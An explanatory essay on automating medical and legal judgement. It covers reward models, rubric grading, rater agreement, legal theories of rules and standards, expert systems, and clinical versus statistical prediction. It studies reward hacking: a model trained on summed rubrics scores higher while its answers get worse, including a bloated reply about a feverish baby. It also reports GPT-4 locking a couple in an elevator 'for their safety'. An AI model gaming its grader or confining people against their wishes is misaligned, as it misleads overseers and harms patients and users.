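# Why professional judgement in medicine and law is hard to automate

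## What is handed over when a professional judgement is automated?

Doctors and lawyers exercise professional judgement when the general knowledge of their field does not settle what is right for one patient or client. They have to decide which facts of the case matter, weigh conflicting aims, such as relieving pain and avoiding dependence, and commit to an answer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now want software to do some of this work. They mostly ask people, including professionals, to assess the software's answers, and then train it on those assessments. For this to work, someone has to supply a preference specification, a statement of what counts as a better or worse answer that is precise enough to train or test a machine on.

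*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical training methods, uses the request "My baby has a fever" as an example. Suppose a parent types this into a chatbot. If the baby is ten months old, alert and drinking well, a good reply explains how to care for the child at home and which signs should prompt a call to a doctor. If the baby is three weeks old, the same reply is dangerous, because a fever at that age may be the only visible sign of a serious infection. The chatbot should tell the parent to take the baby to a hospital immediately.

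In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released 30 legal tasks modelled on the work of large commercial firms. One task is to revise the indemnification clause in a warrant agreement so that it favours the client more. An indemnification clause is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of another, and a warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. A lawyer given only that instruction can't tell which side the client is on. If the client is making the promise, the lawyer would narrow it with a cap on the amount and a list of excluded losses, but the same edits would harm a client who relies on the promise.

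Neither request calls for obscure knowledge. On the medical side, at least, missing knowledge is no longer a good explanation for why the strongest models might get such things wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models in September 2026 on 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. All fourteen cleared the 60% pass mark, and the two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7%. The format flatters them, though: across the models, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the researchers withheld the answer choices. (Some of that fall may come from questions that make little sense without their options.)

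Results on law examinations are more mixed. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on objective Indian law examinations. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, met the threshold for Taiwan's bar examination, but none reached the pass mark for judges and prosecutors. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that two of eight models (Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) passed on Thai bar essays, compared with 15 of 42 students. So knowledge and legal writing still account for some of the difficulty. But examiners select the relevant facts for the candidate, whereas a worried parent talking to a doctor may never mention the baby's age. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) traces the weakness of medical models to dealing with patients who tell only part of the story, and concludes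 that "the deficit is not knowledge".

### Answering, deciding and grading

"Automating judgement" can mean giving a machine any of three jobs, and people often run them together.

Answering means producing the reply to the parent or the redraft of the clause, while a person still chooses what to do with it. Deciding means that the output settles the matter, as when software assigns the baby a place in the emergency queue or determines that the clause does not cover a loss. Grading means judging whether an answer was good, as a senior doctor does with a trainee's notes or a partner with an associate's draft.

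Grading supplies both the training signal and the test for machines that answer or decide, so handing it over is riskier than it looks, even though no patient or client is waiting for the result. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in mental health, where a small number of specialists rate a system's outputs and developers use the ratings for training, for safety filters and for deciding whether to release the system. While a wrong answer harms one patient, a wrong grading standard pushes every later answer in the same direction, and the system will appear to improve on a test built on that standard.

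### From an expert's opinion to a model's behaviour

Expert feedback can be a score, a choice, a correction or a written reason, but training mostly uses scores and choices. An expert either scores an answer against a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) or chooses the better of two answers, which researchers call comparative judgement.

The classic way of turning choices into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with a team of 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and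 colleagues, 2022). The first training set had about 13,000 prompts and included example answers written by contractors. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several machine-written answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. In the last step, which used no human labelling, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

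The method works well enough that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

A reward model does its work with one number per answer. In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

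P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is one point higher, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If half the doctors prefer a reply that sends the parent straight to hospital and half prefer one that first asks the baby's age, the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. It would also be zero if every doctor had found the replies equally good and flipped a coin, so the rewards don't distinguish firm disagreement from indifference.

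The process is slightly different with a rubric. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the parts. A judge model, which is a language model used as an automated grader in place of the human expert, returns a yes or no for each criterion. A reward function combines these verdicts into a single number, usually the points earned divided by the points available. Training then proceeds as before.

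Expert judgement enters this process only when someone writes the criteria, scores or compares answers, or checks the automated grader, but it can be lost at almost any stage.

Some of a professional's judgement is never handed over. A psychiatrist rating a chatbot's reply sees only the text, without the patient's face, history or tone of voice. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same reply may help one user and harm another for reasons the rater cannot observe. The result also depends on who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

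Reducing an opinion to a number loses more information. One doctor may prefer a reply because it asks for the baby's age, another because it is shorter. If only the choice is recorded, their answers look identical, and the reward model has to infer from other examples which feature led to the preference.

In some recent medical work, models imitate expert judgement and experts check only a small sample of the output. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) used a grader with 8 billion parameters to set the rewards on open-ended medical questions, and checked it against a doctor's label on each of 200 sampled verdicts. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), language models both generated and applied the grading criteria, while two medical experts rated the quality of a limited sample of the criteria. Its ethical statement warns that errors in the criteria or the grading can become training signals and reinforce unsafe answers.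 Automated grading is attractive because it is cheap and consistent, but a biased grader repeats its bias in every training example. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, whereas model feedback has little noise but a lot of bias.

The last problem is the hardest to see from the training figures. A reward model or automated grader only approximates what the experts wanted, and optimisation leads the model to answers where the two differ. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model every 20 training steps with both the automated grader that supplied the rewards and a stronger one from a different model family. The stronger grader's score rose and then fell, while the training grader's score kept improving.

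Suppose a rubric for advice about a feverish baby gives 5 points for establishing the baby's age and sending a newborn to hospital, and 2 points each for advice on fluids, clothing, taking a temperature and when to call back. A reply that meets only the first criterion earns 5 of 13 points, while one that skips it and covers everything else earns 8. The rubric's writer gave the first criterion the most weight because they thought it was the most important, but adding up the points lets a reply make up for missing it with easier material.

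*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this pattern in actual training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against medical rubrics whose points were added up as usual, then tested it on HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations with grading criteria. The model's score on the detailed rubrics, the kind that published work usually reports, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. One was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

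No clinician read these answers, because another language model applied the clinicians' criteria. Part of the untrained model's 54.1 came from conservative replies that left most of the detailed requirements unmet. The models tested also had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Still, two automated graders from different model families also preferred the untrained model when they compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric, so the fall does not appear to be caused by one particular checklist.

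### Measuring agreement between experts

All of this assumes that the experts' verdicts are consistent enough to imitate. The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two experts give the same verdict. But two people who are barely paying attention will also agree quite often, especially if nearly every case passes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction with coins. Imagine that each expert decides every case by tossing a biased coin that comes up "pass" as often as that expert really passes answers. The two coins will match some of the time, and kappa measures how far the experts got beyond that, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

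κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the coins, and a negative value means worse than the coins.

Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 chatbot answers. Each passes 77 of them, and they give the same verdict on 76. Those totals fix the whole table:

| | Doctor B passes | Doctor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
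| Doctor A passes | 65 | 12 | 77 |
| Doctor A fails | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

If both doctors passed 77% of answers at random and independently, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.593 and both fail it with probability 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.053, so they would agree by chance about 65% of the time. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.32. This means that the doctors' 76% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The bottom row is more worrying, because Doctor A fails only 11 of the 23 answers that Doctor B fails, and these are the answers that may be unsafe.

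These numbers are close to those in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which reports a 77.0% pass rate and split verdicts in 22.5% of cases, most of which had two graders.

Kappa depends on the pass rate. Had each doctor passed 50 answers instead of 77, and still agreed on 76, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.52. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky without knowing each study's pass rates. With three or more raters, researchers usually average kappa over all the pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, assumes that both raters have the same pass rate when calculating chance agreement, and adds a small correction for sample size.

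For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between the raters or leftover scatter. Suppose a psychiatrist scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They rank the answers identically but never give the same score. The "consistency" form of the ICC is 1 because it ignores the constant gap, while the "absolute agreement" form counts the gap and is about 0.77. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both, because a difference between them shows that some raters are systematically harsher than others.

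Cut-offs for the ICC are conventions, and they vary. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses a common scheme from Koo and Li, in which values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent, while Jafari and colleagues treat 0.40 as the normal minimum. A low ICC can also mislead, because if all the answers in a sample are about equally good, there is little real difference for the raters to detect, and the ICC will be low even when their scores are close together.

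## Why can't experts write the standard down in advance?

Checking how far experts agree takes a lot of their time, because several of them have to read every answer. It would take less time if a panel of doctors met once, agreed on what makes a good reply about a baby with a fever or a patient with chest pain, and wrote it down for the developers. Professions already write documents of this kind, such as hospital protocols and drafting checklists.

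Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes the test in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to settle the test in each case. A machine that can measure speed can apply the speed limit by itself, but if it is given only the standard, it still needs somebody to judge what was reasonable, which is the judgement its developers set out to automate.

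Arguments from legal philosophy, economics, the theory of knowledge and contract theory suggest that experts would fall well short of turning all of their profession's judgement into rules. These arguments rest on different claims, though people often treat them as one, and some are weaker than their reputation suggests.

### Words with unsettled edges

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Nobody can deduce the answer to a case in the penumbra from the rule, so someone has to decide it and take responsibility for the decision.

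In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart thought that we shouldn't want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance, even if our language allowed it. People who write rules don't know every combination of facts that will turn up, or what they would want in the combinations they haven't imagined. A longer list of definitions doesn't remove this problem, which Hart called "open texture". For example, a council that bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has chosen quiet over cars without considering whether to allow a child's electric toy car. When a child brings one to the park, the council has to make its aim more precise.

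In medicine, this point about aims matters more than the point about vocabulary. Suppose a panel writes "reassure the patient when serious illness is unlikely" and defines "unlikely" as a chance below 1%. The rule is now precise, but the panel may never have thought about a patient who lives four hours from a hospital, or one who ignores symptoms for months whenever a doctor sounds relaxed. The rule still applies to these patients, and Hart objected that such rules settle questions "in the dark".

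Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic, thought Hart had conceded too little. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a working military truck displayed in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it should fall within Hart's settled core, but Fuller argued that we can't tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. Similarly, a medical protocol might send every patient with crushing chest pain to hospital. It would plainly apply to a dying man in a hospice who has refused further hospital treatment, but following it would be wrong.

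Experts can still write some useful rules in advance. Hart himself thought that rules work smoothly in the great mass of ordinary cases, and he explained which areas suit them. A legislature can make a rule against killing because very few circumstances change our view of it, and we can list those, such as self-defence, as exceptions. Carelessness is harder to define in advance because the right precautions depend on the situation. Stopping to look for traffic is usually sensible and very little trouble, but the delay could do great harm if the driver is rushing a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. So the law of negligence uses the standard of reasonable care.

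The case of the feverish baby from the first section is more like killing, which a rule can forbid in advance, than like carelessness, which has to be judged case by case. If the baby is three weeks old, almost no other fact would justify a reply that explains home care, so doctors can write a rule against such replies and developers can use it. Open texture is a serious obstacle only where no single fact outweighs the others.

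### The price of a rule

Economists ask when a rule is worth its cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while the content of a standard is decided afterwards, usually by a court. Rules cost more to make because somebody has to investigate the question and settle it in advance. Standards cost more to use because each person has to work out what the standard requires, and then a court has to do it again.

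Rules suit situations that recur often. Suppose a panel needs 200 hours to research and agree on a rule for one kind of patient, and the rule saves a doctor half an hour each time such a patient appears. The time saved equals the panel's 200 hours only after 400 patients. If a hospital sees ten such patients a year, that takes 40 years, and the medicine will have changed long before then.

Kaplow also separates the question of when the law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is. A speed limit can be one number, or it can vary with the weather, the road and the type of vehicle. A court applying a standard can likewise consider two facts or twenty. People who complain that rules are too blunt for professional work are often objecting to simple rules, and a more detailed rule might satisfy them.

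This argument shows only that writing the standard down often isn't worth experts' while, not that they can't do it. For chatbots, it seems to be worthwhile. A service that answers millions of health questions can spread a panel's cost over far more cases than any hospital can, which is a good reason to write down more than hospitals ever have. But the work of writing a rule is justified only by the cases that share the facts it depends on, and the number of those cases shrinks quickly as the rule takes more facts into account.

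Courts also publish their reasons, and later courts follow earlier decisions, so "reasonable care" gradually gains a meaning that everybody can read. In chatbot training, a rater who gives an answer 4 out of 5 for "appropriate caution" also helps define that standard, but usually only the score is recorded.

### What experts know but can't state

A more radical argument is that experts couldn't write their standards down even with unlimited time. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. For example, we can pick out a familiar face in a crowd of thousands, but most of us can't say how. If a paediatrician's sense that a child looks seriously ill is also tacit, any list of rules she gives will be incomplete.

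Computer scientists tested this in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built "expert systems" out of rules obtained from specialists. One of the most famous was MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. Under one of its several hundred if-then rules, if bacteria are round, grow in chains and take up a particular stain, there is evidence of strength 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, that they are streptococci.

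The specialists couldn't simply recite such rules. The team ran the program on a case, a specialist objected to its conclusion, and together they looked for the rule that was wrong or missing. This was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in the field, called acquiring knowledge from experts the field's bottleneck.

MYCIN did better than Polanyi's argument might lead one to expect. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty members who treated the same cases on paper. So in this narrow field, specialists had stated enough of what they knew for a machine to match them. But doctors still had to examine the patient and type in the findings, and much of the tacit skill probably lies in that work.

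The experts could often have stated what the rules lacked. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. William Clancey, a computer scientist who tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, noticed that the reason was missing, which is that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. Nobody had put this fact in because the program didn't need it in ordinary cases. But a doctor who knows the reason can also tell when to make an exception. Doctors now give doxycycline, a related drug, to children of any age with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, because the infection can kill within days and survival matters far more than stained teeth.

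Experts state much more of what they know when they object to a wrong answer in a real case than when someone asks for their general rules, so tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than it first appears. But their objections still leave out the perceptual part of the skill, and part of the standard can't be written until real cases come up.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the developer of an AI system to an employer. The employer would like a contract that sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract and have long regarded it as impossible in practice. The parties can't foresee everything, and thinking through and drafting more terms costs money. A court may be unable to verify whether a condition was met. Sometimes the parties leave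 a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill it sensibly.

Even a simple agreement has gaps. One of the paper's examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The words don't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People sign such contracts anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. If you pay a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone later puts a vase in her path, she will walk around it because she knows, without reading the contract, that she would be blamed for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks that knowledge and will knock the vase over.

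Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a well-known result in the economics of contracts by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards can be better. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture. In medicine, a grader can check whether a reply mentions fluids more easily than whether a frightened parent would find the one sentence that matters. Heavily rewarding such mentions may make that sentence harder to find, which looks like what happened in the bloated reply about the feverish baby in the first section.

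The comparison with the box-moving robot is dated, however. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and any good one can tell you not to break the vase. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still applies the argument to them, on the grounds that real applications are too complex for anyone to define a reward for every possible input and output. That is true, but a model won't necessarily fill the gaps badly, because it has already learned much of what the worker knows about vases.

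One point still holds, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make it by changing the example. The worker should perhaps let the vase break if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Even a model that can apply all the relevant customs still needs to find out which situation it is in. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of warrant agreements can narrow or widen an indemnity, but it can't learn from those agreements which side its client is on.

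### Two patients with chest discomfort

Each of these arguments leaves some room for written standards. A worked example gives a better idea of how much.

Suppose two patients each report mild chest discomfort to a chatbot, which could give either of two replies. Reply A urges emergency care, while reply B reassures the patient and arranges a follow-up appointment. The replies are otherwise equally clear, polite and accurate. One patient is 68 and has diabetes, which can mask the usual warning signs of a heart attack, so the doctors on the panel prefer reply A. The other is 24 and has had three normal work-ups for the same discomfort in the past few months. The doctors prefer reply B for him because another night in an emergency department would probably find nothing and make him more anxious.

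Now suppose the panel wants a single scoring formula with fixed weights:

score = w₁ × (urges emergency care) + w₂ × (reassures and arranges follow-up)

Each bracket is 1 if the reply does the thing and 0 if it doesn't, so reply A scores w₁ and reply B scores w₂. w₁ must be larger than w₂ to get the older patient right, but smaller to get the younger patient right. The formula will therefore get at least one of the patients wrong, whatever weights the panel chooses.

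Adding the patient's details as extra terms doesn't help. If the formula awards 10 points because the patient has diabetes, both replies receive the 10 points and the gap between them stays the same. The details have to change the *weights*. For instance, the panel could fix w₂ at 5 and calculate w₁ like this:

w₁ = 4 + 3 (if diabetic) + 2 (if over 60) − 3 (if recent work-ups were normal)

Reply A wins for the older patient because w₁ is 9, while reply B wins for the younger one because w₁ is 1. This is an improvement, and it would take only 21 numbers to handle 20 yes/no facts.

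The scoring system works as long as each fact counts for the same amount whatever the other facts are. But the normal work-ups are reassuring only if today's discomfort feels like the earlier episodes. If the young man now has a new kind of pain that spreads to his jaw, the deduction of 3 for those work-ups should shrink or disappear. The panel can add a correction for each pair of facts that interact this way, but 20 facts make 190 pairs, which brings the total to up to 211 numbers. Groups of three or more facts may need corrections too.

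If any combination of facts might matter, the panel needs a separate judgement for every context. Ten yes/no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts, which a doctor could judge in about 17 hours at one minute each. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 contexts, which would take about 17,500 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Kaplow's economic case for writing rules weakens at the same rate, because each rule would apply to fewer conversations. A million conversations spread evenly over 1,024 contexts would leave nearly a thousand in each, and a rule for each context might be worth writing. With twenty facts, there would be only about one conversation per context.

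That is the worst case. Some facts settle the matter on their own, as killing does in Hart's example. If an electrocardiogram shows a heart attack in progress, the other 19 facts hardly matter to the choice between these two replies, so a single line can replace half the table. Many other combinations will never occur. Formulas fitted to recorded outcomes often predict well with only a few weights, although predicting a heart attack is a different task from deciding what to say to the patient. So a large number of facts isn't enough to make a written standard fail. Written standards fail when many facts interact, and often only an expert in the field can tell whether they do.

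### A new rubric for every case

One reply is that experts don't need a single formula for all patients. They can write a rubric for each case after reading it, as doctors did for HealthBench. The rubric for the 68-year-old would give points for urging emergency care, and the rubric for the 24-year-old would give points for arranging follow-up and might deduct some for sending him back to hospital. No weight would have to work for both patients, so the contradiction between w₁ and w₂ would disappear.

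In Kaplow's terms, this replaces a rule with a standard that gets its content once the facts are known. It also addresses Hart's worry about unforeseen combinations of facts, at least for the cases in the collection, because the expert sees each combination before she judges it.

The expert still has to exercise her judgement on every case to write its rubric. If a rubric takes 20 minutes, 1,000 cases take 333 hours. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend on a test or a training set, because developers can then use the rubrics to score any number of answers from any number of models. But a patient who writes to the chatbot tomorrow will have no rubric, because no doctor has read his message and written one. To help him, the model must have learned something from the old cases that carries over to his.

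### Learning the pattern from examples

The alternative is to let a model learn the standard from experts' judgements instead of writing it down. A reward model takes the patient's message as input along with the reply, so it can in effect give urgency more weight for one patient than for another without anyone having to list a million contexts. If similar cases call for similar answers, a few thousand judgements may be enough. This also gets around part of Polanyi's problem, since a doctor can choose the better reply without being able to explain her choice.

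But examples are ambiguous too, as Hart described in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to guess which details matter, such as whether he must use his left hand or put the hat under the seat, as his father did. He will probably guess right, because he already knows what sort of thing adults care about in church.

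The two chest patients pose the same puzzle for a learner. They differ in age, in diabetes and in their recent tests, and both judgements fit a rule based on age alone. A model that learned this rule would reassure a 30-year-old diabetic who has never had a work-up. It might avoid this mistake by drawing on the medical texts in its training, much as the boy draws on what he knows about churches, but the two examples do nothing to prevent it.

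To rule the mistake out, somebody has to show the model cases that differ in one fact at a time. The three differences make eight possible patients, so the doctors would need to judge six more. With 20 facts they can't judge every combination, so they have to pick the contrasts that matter most. Learning from examples saves the expert from stating rules, but she still has to choose informative cases, judge them, and check what the model does with patients unlike any in the collection. If she also records why she preferred a reply, the model has less to infer.

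### Principles for models to interpret

As a middle course, some developers write down general principles and leave a model to apply them. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 and used for its Claude models, a language model compares two answers and picks the one that better follows a principle drawn at random from a list. These choices become training data. The principles are mostly standards in the lawyers' sense, so the model has to work out what they require in each case.

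*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when rules are written in advance. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was running an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there had begun to do more harm than good.

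To measure the problem more systematically, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one on equal treatment and one on wanting only humanity's benefit, the models split in more than 85%. A single dissenter counted as a split, so a split doesn't necessarily mean wide disagreement. Still, all five models were given the same wording, and a developer who swapped one judge for another would have changed the training signal.

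He and colleagues then tried two remedies from the law. Courts read statutes using general guidelines called "canons", such as interpreting terms narrowly or in light of their purpose. For the five rules that divided the judges most, the researchers told all the judges to follow the same canon. This generally reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the twelve canons helped. Hart had predicted this, writing that canons can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because their general words need interpreting too.

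Rewording the rules had a much larger effect. The researchers had one model read each rule in twelve ways and measured disagreement from 0, when all the readings give the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly. They picked five more rules that scored badly and had another model revise them. On 5,000 new conversations, "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, and its revision, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033. The other four rules improved similarly.

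At least some of the new agreement about the torture rule, though, may have come from requiring less. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision only requires it not to "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe obviously complies with the revised rule, whereas readers could reasonably disagree about whether it breaks the original by not opposing torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. A medical panel that revised its criteria until every grader agreed would run the same risk, since "mentions when to seek care" is easier to agree on than "conveys the right degree of urgency".

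Clear principles can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A reply should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety. If accuracy comes first, the best reply may list alarming possibilities, but if avoiding anxiety comes first, it may tell the user to relax and get some sleep. All three principles are sensible, but the list alone doesn't rank them.

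Buyl and colleagues checked how often principles conflict in two public collections of human preferences about the safety of chatbot answers. They asked GPT-4o which of two answers, if either, each of 21 general principles favoured. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither answer. Making principles more specific reduces conflict, but they then apply to fewer cases, and adding more principles to cover the remaining cases tends to bring the conflict back.

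The human raters often went against the principles even when the principles all agreed. They did so 28.9% of the time in the collection built by Anthropic, and 14.4% of the time for overall preference in the one from Peking University. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The raters never received this list of principles, and it was GPT-4o that judged whether the principles agreed. A rater may have had a good reason that was not among the 21 principles, or may have read one of them differently, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

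When principles conflict, a rater's choice shows which one he or she put first. Buyl and colleagues used such choices to infer how the human raters and several models ranked the principles. They then calculated the share of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order to the humans. This share was 14% and 21% for two reward models trained on Anthropic's collection. For the language models trained with those reward models, it was 71% (Llama-3 8B) and 44% (Mistral-7B), slightly worse than before the training. The reward models reflected the raters' priorities fairly well, but training with them mostly failed to pass those priorities on to the models that would answer users.

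Part of this gap may arise because the researchers asked the language models to choose between two answers, whereas the training had taught them to write answers. The models were also small, and the raters were not doctors or lawyers. But if the result holds for larger systems, a panel that managed to write down and rank its principles would still have to check whether the trained model ranks them in the same order.

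## If formulas out-predict experts, why not let a formula decide?

The methods described so far all try to copy an expert's judgement into a machine, which makes sense only if the judgement is worth copying. Psychologists have had strong evidence since the 1950s that, in forecasting what will happen to a person, a formula simple enough to work out by hand usually does at least as well as an expert.

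### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, somebody enters the facts into a formula and accepts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The expert was clearly more accurate in at most one of them.

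One early study compared a formula's forecasts of how psychiatric patients would respond to shock therapy with those of the hospital's psychiatric staff. The formula did much better, even though the staff probably had an unfair advantage, because a staff meeting also rated how well the patients had done. The formula's inputs were rather vague clinical impressions. So the psychiatrists' impressions contained useful information, but the staff lost most of it when they combined the impressions into a forecast.

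*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 such studies from medicine, psychology and other fields. The formula was clearly more accurate in about 64 of them, the expert was clearly more accurate in only 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate. Nearly half the studies were ties, so the common summary that "formulas beat experts" is a little too strong. But even when the two tie, the formula has the advantage of costing almost nothing to run.

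### Why even bad formulas do well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the formulas' advantage over experts owed little to careful tuning by statisticians. Dawes and a colleague built deliberately crude formulas for several prediction problems where they had both human forecasts and real outcomes. After putting all the facts on a common scale, they gave every fact the same weight in some formulas and used random weights in others. They fixed only the direction of the random weights, so that better grades, for instance, always raised the forecast. The table shows how closely each set of forecasts correlated with the real outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

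| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year graduate grades, by 80 students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

For the second column of numbers, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's own forecasts, without looking at the outcomes, and then used the formula in the judge's place. Surprisingly, the formulas predicted the outcomes more accurately than the judges did.

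The usual explanation is that formulas are consistent. A formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time, whereas a person may read the same file differently after an alarming case or at the end of a long day. This unwanted variation, called noise, can make forecasts much less accurate. Suppose a judge's forecasts would correlate 0.50 with the outcome if she always followed her own policy, but random scatter makes up half the variance in her actual forecasts. Those forecasts will correlate only about 0.35 with the outcome, which is close to what happened with the student judges.

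The exact weights matter much less. Even if two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double produce forecasts that correlate 0.80. The correlation is higher when the facts tend to go together, as test scores and grades do.

Dawes still saw a need for experts, because somebody has to know which facts to look at and whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

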